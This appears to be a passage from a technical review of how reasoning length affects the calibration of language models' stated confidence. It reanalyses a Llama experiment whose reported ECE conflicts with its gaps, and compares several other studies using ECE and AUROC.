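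The small sample doesn't explain the conflict, because the bound holds for any number of answers and noise tends to make ECE too large, as *V-ECE* (2026) also notes. The variation between seeds is also too small to explain it. That variation was greatest at medium reasoning, where two standard deviations above the mean is 0.148, still less than half the gap.

The paper doesn't mention the conflict, and it lists too few individual answers for a reader to recalculate either column. But if the accuracies and gaps are right, they determine mean confidence and restrict ECE to a narrow range. With heavy reasoning, for example, mean confidence is 0.739 + 0.245 = 0.984, so ECE must be between 0.245 and 0.245 + 2 × (1 − 0.984) = 0.277.

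| Model and reasoning | Implied mean confidence | Reported ECE | Possible ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, none | 0.954 | 0.044 | 0.49–0.59 |
| 8B, light | 0.981 | 0.104 | 0.25–0.29 |
| 8B, medium | 0.989 | 0.050 | 0.34–0.36 |
| 8B, heavy | 0.984 | 0.015 | 0.25–0.28 |
| 70B, none | 0.980 | 0.035 | 0.16–0.20 |

On these figures, the 8B model was worst calibrated without reasoning. Its ECE fell by about half with light reasoning, rose somewhat with medium and fell again with heavy. The ranges for light and heavy reasoning overlap, so either could have the lowest ECE. Without reasoning, the 8B and 70B models have almost the same reported ECE, but the possible ranges put the 8B model's ECE at least 2.5 times as high as the 70B model's.

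Other experiments make the implied confidences believable. Cacioli tested seven small instruction-tuned models, which stated at least 95% confidence in an average of 91.7% of their readable replies. The lowest rate for any of the models was 72.4%. For Llama-3.3-70B on table questions, Voss reports a mean confidence of 0.985, a gap of 0.296 between confidence and accuracy, and a ten-bin ECE of 0.302. The ECE is just above the gap, as we would expect when a model is nearly always certain. These results don't confirm the accuracies that Hiremath and Hiremath report, because those depend on their own questions.

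### Accuracy accounts for nearly all the change

The 8B model's mean confidence varied by 0.035 across the four budgets, while its accuracy varied by 0.278. From light to medium reasoning, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 0.087, of which 0.079 came from lower accuracy and 0.008 from higher confidence. ECE follows accuracy just as closely. The middle of each possible ECE range in the table is the gap plus 1 − mean confidence, which equals 1 − accuracy, the error rate.

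The experiment is a poor test of the lock-in theory, which predicts that confidence keeps growing as the model reasons. Mean stated confidence was already 0.954 without reasoning, so it could rise by at most 0.046, even if reasoning strongly reinforced the model's first guess. Testing the theory requires a model, or a way of measuring confidence, that gives lower values before reasoning.

Whether ECE changed direction therefore depends almost entirely on whether accuracy really fell between light and medium reasoning. The measured drop, from 0.732 to 0.653, is about 11 answers in 141. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the usual normal approximation below a few hundred data points, so an exact test is safer here. If all 141 answers at each budget were usable and independent, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.20, which means that chance alone would produce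 a difference at least this large about one time in five.

The answers aren't independent, though, because three runs of the same question tend to give similar results. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that accounting for related questions can more than triple the standard error on popular benchmarks. With three runs per question, repetition can multiply the standard error by at most √3, or about 1.7. It reaches that maximum if all three runs always agree, which leaves only 47 independent results per budget. The drop is then three or four questions, and one that large would occur by chance at least half the time.

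These tests treat the two budgets as separate samples. Comparing the same questions at both budgets could be more sensitive, for example if 11 questions each had one fewer right answer at medium reasoning and none had more, but the paper doesn't give the results for individual questions that this would require. On the published figures, the drop at medium reasoning and the resulting rise in ECE are both within sampling noise.

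The evidence for an improvement from no reasoning to light reasoning is much stronger. Even with only 47 independent results per budget, the exact test gives a p-value of about 0.02. If the accuracies are right and the missing answers didn't distort them, a little reasoning made this model more accurate and less overconfident. The experiment gives no clear evidence of further change beyond light reasoning.

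Hiremath and Hiremath call their estimates indicative, don't claim statistical significance and describe medium reasoning as indistinguishable from no reasoning in ECE. They report that ECE was higher with light reasoning than with no reasoning or heavy reasoning in all three seeds. But that comparison uses the ECE figures that conflict with the gaps, so agreement between seeds doesn't make it reliable.

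They also concede that they tested only Llama models and didn't try other wordings for the budget prompts. They recommend repeating the experiment with at least 500 trick questions and a response format that guarantees a readable answer and confidence.

### Are the confident errors concentrated?

Hiremath and Hiremath expect their data to contain a small cluster of disastrously overconfident answers among mostly well-calibrated ones, but they leave plotting confidence against outcome for individual answers to future work.

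The accuracy and gap figures rule out a small cluster of wrong answers hidden behind a low ECE. The share of wrong answers was 54% without reasoning and still 26% with heavy reasoning.

With mean confidence at 0.984, the reported ECE of 0.015 at heavy reasoning would require an accuracy of at least 0.97, or at most 4 wrong answers out of 141. But the reported accuracy implies about 37 wrong answers.

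Those wrong answers must also have had high confidence. Even if every right answer had a confidence of 1, the wrong ones would need an average of 0.245 / 0.261 = 0.94 to bring the overall mean to 0.984. The model was therefore often wrong while nearly certain, as Hiremath and Hiremath say. But a correctly computed ECE would have been about 0.25 or more, which would have made the problem obvious, so their experiment isn't an example of a low ECE hiding confident mistakes.

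The errors could still fall mostly on certain questions or categories. The paper lists 11 wrong answers, all with a stated confidence of 1. In one, the model answered 27 instead of 512; in another, it answered Saturday instead of Friday. According to the table's caption, all 11 come from the no-reasoning condition, but one comes from light reasoning. The other ten come from ten different categories, which doesn't suggest concentration, though a hand-picked list can't show how the errors were distributed. None of the 11 comes from medium or heavy reasoning, where examples would be most relevant to a claim about the dangers of longer reasoning.

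A chart in the paper shows the number of wrong answers in each category that had a confidence of at least 0.90. Counting, set theory, spatial reasoning and semantic questions have the most. The chart combines both models, all budgets and all seeds, so one difficult question could add as many as 15 errors to its category, 12 from the 8B model and 3 from the 70B model. It also doesn't show the total number of answers in each category.

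Hiremath and Hiremath also cite the syllogism question, which the model answered "yes" at confidence 1 both without reasoning and with light reasoning. They interpret this as a sign that brief reasoning reinforces an early commitment. But the two answers come from separate runs, and the second run did not include the first answer. The light reasoning failed to prevent the mistake, but it had no earlier answer to reinforce. A model that had learned the wrong rule would behave the same way.

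The researchers decided against comparing each question across seeds because the sample was small. Such a comparison would be difficult with only three runs per budget. If the model had a 50% chance of answering each of the 47 questions correctly, it would get about six of them wrong in all three runs by chance.

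## What other experiments found when models reasoned longer

Other researchers have tested whether longer reasoning improves calibration, most with far more questions than the 47 in the Llama experiment. Their results conflict. They lengthened the reasoning in different ways and used different signals to measure confidence, and only some calculated expected calibration error (ECE).

### A wide range of budgets

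Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, tested how well Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash could predict experts' confidence in statements about climate change. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change labels many statements in its reports as having low, medium, high or very high confidence. The researchers asked Gemini to predict the hidden labels of 300 such statements, using thinking budgets from 0 to 24,576 tokens.

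| Thinking budget (tokens) | Labels predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| 0 | 41.7% |
| 64–192 (best result) | 45.0% |
| 768 (worst result) | 35.7% |
| 24,576 | 41.7% |

Accuracy changed direction twice, but chance may explain much of this. The initial rise was 10 statements out of 300. The later fall was 28 statements, or about 9 percentage points, but it compares the best budget with the worst. Even if ten budgets were equally good, testing each on a new set of 300 statements would typically produce a gap of about that size between the best and worst. Lacombe and colleagues used the same statements at every budget, which should reduce the chance variation by an amount that depends on how many predictions changed.

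They repeated the test with substances and exposures that the International Agency for Research on Cancer has classified by how strong the evidence is that they cause cancer. Accuracy fell from 66.9% to 62.4% as soon as Gemini reasoned at all. It was 62.2% at the largest budget, so it did not recover as it had on climate statements.

Lacombe and colleagues measured overconfidence by scoring the climate labels from 0 (low) to 3 (very high) and comparing Gemini's average score with the experts'. Gemini was 6% overconfident without reasoning and 21.3% with a budget of 384 tokens. On the cancer list, its overconfidence rose from 15.6% to 35.6% by 320 tokens.

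This differs from the overconfidence that ECE measures. If Gemini predicts "high" for a statement that experts labelled "medium", it has overestimated the scientific evidence. It could still be well calibrated about its own predictions, for example by giving each one a confidence of 0.4 and getting 40% of them right. The researchers did not ask Gemini how confident it was in its predictions, and they did not report ECE. In their experiment, a little reasoning made Gemini rate scientific claims as more certain, which resembles the drift toward stronger beliefs that He and colleagues found.

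The accuracy results suggest one way ECE could rise and then fall as the reasoning budget grows. If a model is nearly certain of every answer, a real drop in accuracy at medium budgets would make ECE peak there.

### Low, medium and high effort

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* measured ECE directly, using the confidence that OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet stated as a number. OpenAI offers low, medium and high effort as settings. For Claude, the researchers estimated how many thinking tokens each level corresponded to and set those numbers as budgets. They averaged the two models' results on five question sets, and the effect of more effort depended on the set:

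- On the GPQA science questions, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%.
- On StrategyQA, where the models already did fairly well, neither figure changed much.
- On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that the models mostly got wrong, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose much more.

If the GPQA figures are percentage points and nearly all the ECE came from overconfidence, mean confidence must have risen by about 5 points, roughly half as much as accuracy.

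More effort improved calibration on average across the five sets. The abstract instead emphasizes that models become more overconfident with deeper reasoning, which is true of SimpleQA and of the questions the models got wrong at every level, but not of the average. More effort also made the models less likely to give a readable answer in the requested format, especially on science questions with a lot of notation, so the levels may not cover exactly the same questions.

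The researchers also tried using extra reasoning to judge confidence. A new session received the first session's reasoning and answer, and rated how likely the answer was to be right. In the mildest version, the model was told only to give a rating. In the two stricter versions, it was also told to find flaws in the reasoning, and in the strictest, it was not shown the original confidence.

On one chemistry question, o3-mini gave a wrong answer with 95% confidence. The mild prompt left its confidence at 95%, while the two stricter prompts lowered it to 75% and 80%. Over the three hardest question sets, the mild prompt slightly raised average ECE and the stricter prompts lowered it. But the strictest prompt raised ECE on StrategyQA, probably because it also lowered confidence in right answers.

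*Reasoning about Uncertainty* found that this second look improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but worsened it for Claude. The share of Claude's confidence ratings between 0.90 and 0.95 nearly doubled.

### Forcing a model to keep reasoning

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, used budget forcing on DeepSeek-R1-32B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of a larger reasoning model. The largest budget was about 3,500 tokens. The model answered 270 questions, about half mathematical and half factual, and stated its confidence as a percentage.

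With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, accuracy rose from 41% to 63% and AUROC from 0.56 to 0.80. The model's average confidence stayed near 95% when it was right and fell to about 80% when it was wrong.

Podolak and Verma don't report ECE, but these averages give a rough estimate of the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. With reasoning, mean confidence was about 0.89 (0.63 × 0.95 + 0.37 × 0.80) and accuracy was 0.63, so the gap was about 0.26. Without reasoning, confidence in wrong answers was higher than 80%, and the gap was at least 0.45. Reasoning greatly reduced overconfidence, but ECE was still at least about 0.26 because it can't be smaller than this gap. Users could tell much better which answers to check, but they still couldn't take the percentages literally.

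On the factual questions, reasoning barely changed accuracy (51% without reasoning and 53% with 200 tokens), but AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.84. Better answers can't account for that improvement. Part of it may come from learning to tell obscure questions from easy ones, since the questions came from three datasets of very different difficulty.

Podolak and Verma conclude that DeepSeek has no hidden estimate of its own uncertainty and can state a reliable confidence only after writing out alternatives. To test this, they gave its reasoning to GPT-4o-mini and had it estimate how likely DeepSeek was to choose each answer mentioned there. With about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, the uncertainty in GPT-4o-mini's estimates identified mistakes about as well as DeepSeek's stated confidence (AUROC 0.841 versus 0.851).

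This shows that the text contains useful information about confidence, but the conclusion goes further than the evidence. The rank correlation between the two signals had a magnitude of only 0.57, so they often ordered the answers differently. DeepSeek also had an AUROC of 0.66 on factual questions without reasoning, which suggests that it had some information about its uncertainty from the start.

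The prompt may have contributed to the result. It included instructions for the model to keep re-evaluating its confidence as it reasoned and to avoid overestimating it. A model that uses its reasoning budget this way may behave differently from one that only tries to solve the problem.

### Reasoning switched on or off

Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with models from the same four families that were not trained to reason or had reasoning switched off. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six datasets and placed its confidence in one of ten bands. The researchers report that the reasoning models had better ECE, Brier scores and AUROC in 33 of 36 comparisons.

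The count from their detailed tables is slightly lower. DeepSeek-R1-32B had a higher ECE than its non-reasoning counterpart on the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro (0.105 against 0.094), which the researchers don't list as an exception. The rows for the reasoning models QwQ and Qwen3 are also identical to three decimal places on all six datasets, probably because of a copying error. Adding this exception to their list and dropping one of the duplicate rows gives a count of 26 of 30.

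Reasoning models were usually more accurate on the four datasets that call for reasoning, which lowers ECE even if confidence stays the same. Accuracy was similar on the other two, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, which test factual knowledge, so they are a better check of whether confidence changed. On NonambigQA, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was less accurate than GLM-4 (57% against 64%), yet it had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643). Its lower ECE must therefore come from lower confidence.

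The advantage in ECE depends heavily on how the model states its confidence. Yoon and colleagues repeated the factual tests with a request for a plain number instead of a band. These are the ECEs on NonambigQA:

| Model pair | Bands, no reasoning | Bands, reasoning | Number, no reasoning | Number, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 / DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.297 | 0.195 | 0.374 | 0.380 |
| GLM-4 / GLM-Z1 | 0.246 | 0.209 | 0.217 | 0.306 |
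| EXAONE 3.5 / EXAONE Deep | 0.302 | 0.288 | 0.357 | 0.330 |
| Qwen3, thinking off / on | 0.403 | 0.226 | 0.379 | 0.380 |

When models gave their confidence as a plain number instead of a band, reasoning lowered ECE in only one of the four pairs. It still raised AUROC in all four, so the reasoning models' confidence better separated correct answers from wrong ones. On the easier TriviaQA questions, the reasoning models still had lower ECE with plain numbers. But for DeepSeek-R1-32B, asking for a number instead of a band raised ECE on TriviaQA from 0.042 to 0.184, a larger change than the difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models in either format.

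Hiremath and Hiremath asked for a plain number, so their result may partly reflect this choice.

### Calibration partway through an answer

To see how calibration changes as a model reasons, Yoon and colleagues cut each chain of reasoning at every tenth of its length and asked the model for an answer and its confidence in that answer. They used the two factual datasets because stopping early hardly changed accuracy on them.

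For the reasoning models, calibration generally improved from the start of the chain to the end. On TriviaQA, GLM-Z1's ECE fell by about 0.016 with each additional tenth of the chain. Qwen3's ECE in thinking mode fell by only about 0.005 per tenth, which was not statistically significant. The non-reasoning models, which also wrote out steps before answering, showed no consistent improvement. On NonambigQA, their Brier scores were best before they had written any reasoning.

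These rates come from straight lines fitted to the results, which can't show whether ECE changed direction. If ECE fell from 0.20 to 0.08 and then rose to 0.12, a straight line would still slope downward. Each tenth is also a fraction of a chain whose length the model chose, so the results don't show what would happen if the model had to keep reasoning past the point where it stopped.

Yoon and colleagues then looked for the part of the reasoning that improves calibration. They had GPT-4.1 edit DeepSeek-R1-32B's reasoning and gave the edited text back to the model, which then answered and stated its confidence.

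| Reasoning the model received | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.195 |
| Phrases such as "maybe" removed | 0.109 | 0.262 |
| Alternatives and backtracking removed | 0.161 | 0.341 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.359 |

Accuracy hardly differed among the first three rows, so the differences in ECE come from changes in confidence. Reasoning that only supported the final answer left ECE about as high as no reasoning. This fits the idea that elaborating on a first guess makes a model overconfident, while considering alternatives counteracts that overconfidence. But removing the alternatives also shortened the text, so the edit changed the amount of reasoning as well as its content.

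Ordinary models can also learn this style from examples. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029 when Yoon and colleagues showed it three samples of DeepSeek-R1-32B's reasoning. Its accuracy rose by less than two percentage points, so nearly all of the improvement must have come from better-calibrated confidence.

### Confidence before and after solving

In *Beyond Calibration: Temporal LLM Confidence Assessment Across Languages and Local Settings*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, before they attempted a problem, how likely they were to solve it. Kale then had the models solve it step by step, showed them their own answer and asked for the probability that it was right. The experiment used 750 trivia questions, 500 mathematics problems and 400 logic puzzles.

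Kale compared both confidences with the same answers, so accuracy is the same before and after, and any difference in ECE must come from confidence. This design avoids the main problem in comparing calibration across budgets.

| | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.567 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
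| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.679 | 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.767 | 0.695 |

On logic puzzles, solving the problem improved GPT-5.4's calibration, lowering its ECE by 0.197, but worsened Claude's, raising its ECE by 0.131. Each estimate has a 95% margin of error of about 0.04 to 0.05, so chance is unlikely to explain either change.

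The logic results also show that ECE can fall while AUROC hardly changes, as happened with GPT-5.4. Its lower ECE probably came from a general drop in confidence, with little improvement in separating correct answers from wrong ones. On mathematics, Claude's AUROC rose from 0.5, no better than chance, to 0.791, so solving those problems made its confidence a better guide to which answers were wrong.

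This experiment compares only two points, so it can't show what happens at intermediate amounts of reasoning. The model also estimates different things at the two points: its general chance of success before solving, and whether a particular answer is correct afterwards. The second request described the answer as the model's own, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that this wording made Llama-3.1-8B more confident. The wording could have contributed to the increase in Claude's ECE on logic, but it can't easily explain why GPT-5.4 improved.

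### Answers that ran long

*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) grouped answers by how long the models chose to reason, with a limit of 32,000 tokens. The study measured the ECE of stated confidence on graduate-level questions from GPQA Diamond and SuperGPQA. Below 10,000 tokens, ECE showed no clear trend. Above that length, it rose modestly for the smaller models, but not for DeepSeek-R1, the largest reasoning model tested.

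Accuracy and confidence fell at similar rates as answers got longer, so ECE stayed roughly flat. DeepSeek-R1's confidence dropped most sharply on long answers, which probably kept its ECE low.

The models chose how long their answers were, so the rise past 10,000 tokens could be due to harder questions, or to noise if few answers were that long. DeepSeek-R1 produced no extremely long answers, so its result doesn't show how it would behave at the lengths where smaller models got worse.

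### How the confidence signal changes the result

Most of these experiments used the model's stated confidence. *The Cost of Reasoning* compared several other confidence signals in models that process images and text, including Gemma 3, InternVL3 and Qwen3-VL. The models answered with and without step-by-step reasoning on four datasets, ranging from visual mathematics to identifying pet breeds.

The researchers judged each signal by its prediction rejection ratio. To calculate it, they rejected the least confident answers first and tracked how the error rate fell among the rest. The ratio is the improvement over rejecting answers at random, divided by the improvement a perfect ordering would give. A value of 1 means the signal ranks every wrong answer below every right one, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

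Reasoning generally made confidence signals based on the answer's token probabilities worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, even when accuracy improved. Agreement among ten sampled answers stayed reliable and often improved. Results were mixed for a version of P(True), which uses the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether its answer is correct. The decline in token-probability signals was even larger between an ordinary Qwen3-VL model and a version trained to reason.

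They attribute the decline to answer tokens that repeat a conclusion already reached in the reasoning. Agreement between samples avoids this problem because each sample reasons separately and can reach a different conclusion. However, Althoubi found that reasoning also makes wrong answers more likely to match.

These results concern how answers rank by confidence, which is close to what AUROC measures. They don't imply that ECE rose, because the gain in accuracy could have lowered it even as the token probabilities became less useful for identifying mistakes.

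### Why the results disagree

Two of the studies tested Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model, and DeepSeek-R1-32B, a reasoning model from the same family, on factual questions. The two studies got opposite results.

| Dataset | Study | ECE, Qwen2.5-32B | ECE, DeepSeek-R1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Yoon and colleagues | 0.129 | 0.042 |
| NonambigQA | Yoon and colleagues | 0.297 | 0.195 |
| FreshQA | Zeng and colleagues | 0.438 | 0.483 |
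| SimpleQA | Zeng and colleagues | 0.623 | 0.702 |

Differences between the models can't account for this disagreement, so the cause must lie in the questions or the method. One difference in method is that Zeng and colleagues let models decline to answer and calculated ECE only for the questions each model attempted. Qwen2.5-32B declined 2,492 times across the two datasets and DeepSeek-R1-32B only 76 times, so the reasoning model's ECE includes many questions that the other model avoided.

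This explains only part of the difference. On the questions both models attempted, accuracy was almost the same (17.4% and 17.5%), but the reasoning model's ECE was still higher (0.640 against 0.591).

Another likely cause is how each study asked for confidence. Zeng and colleagues asked for a percentage, while Yoon and colleagues used confidence bands for their main results. When Yoon and colleagues asked for a plain number instead, the reasoning model's advantage on NonambigQA disappeared, with ECEs of 0.374 and 0.380. This result is much closer to Zeng and colleagues' findings.

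Question difficulty probably matters too. Neither model got more than 8% of the SimpleQA questions right. When a model lacks a fact, reasoning usually can't supply it, but it can produce supporting details that make a guess seem more plausible. The effort experiment fits this pattern, since ECE fell on GPQA, where reasoning helped a lot, and rose on SimpleQA, where it helped little.

Lack of information may also have limited Gemini on the climate statements. When Lacombe and colleagues let it search the web, accuracy rose from 45.0% to 88.3%, and no thinking budget came close to that. However, the labelled reports are public, so the search may have found the labels.

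But accuracy is only part of the explanation. DeepSeek-R1-32B became better at identifying its mistakes on factual questions even though its accuracy hardly changed. The prompt in that experiment told the model to reconsider its confidence throughout, and Yoon and colleagues also asked models to assess their confidence before stating it. Such instructions may have little effect. When Yoon and colleagues removed the passages about confidence from the reasoning, ECE rose only from 0.042 to 0.063 on TriviaQA and fell slightly on NonambigQA. Removing the alternatives the model had considered had a much larger effect.

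A model's training affects whether it considers alternatives. Step-by-step reasoning did not steadily improve calibration in the non-reasoning models that Yoon and colleagues tested, and Llama-3.1-8B is also a non-reasoning model. When told to reason at length, such a model may write more in support of its first idea, while a reasoning model may be more likely to question its own. The Llama results therefore may not apply to reasoning models, even if the measurements are sound.

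Some of the remaining disagreement comes from the choice of metric. Podolak and Verma report a large improvement because they measured AUROC, although DeepSeek-R1-32B was still overconfident by about 26 percentage points. Lacombe and colleagues report worse calibration because Gemini overestimated the experts' confidence. Calculating ECE for both models could lead to a different conclusion about either one.

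The evidence on reasoning budgets also comes from older models, namely Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1-32B, which all date from 2025. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are newer, but Kale only compared their confidence before and after solving and didn't vary how long they reasoned. So these experiments don't show how ECE changes with the reasoning budget in the leading models of late 2026.
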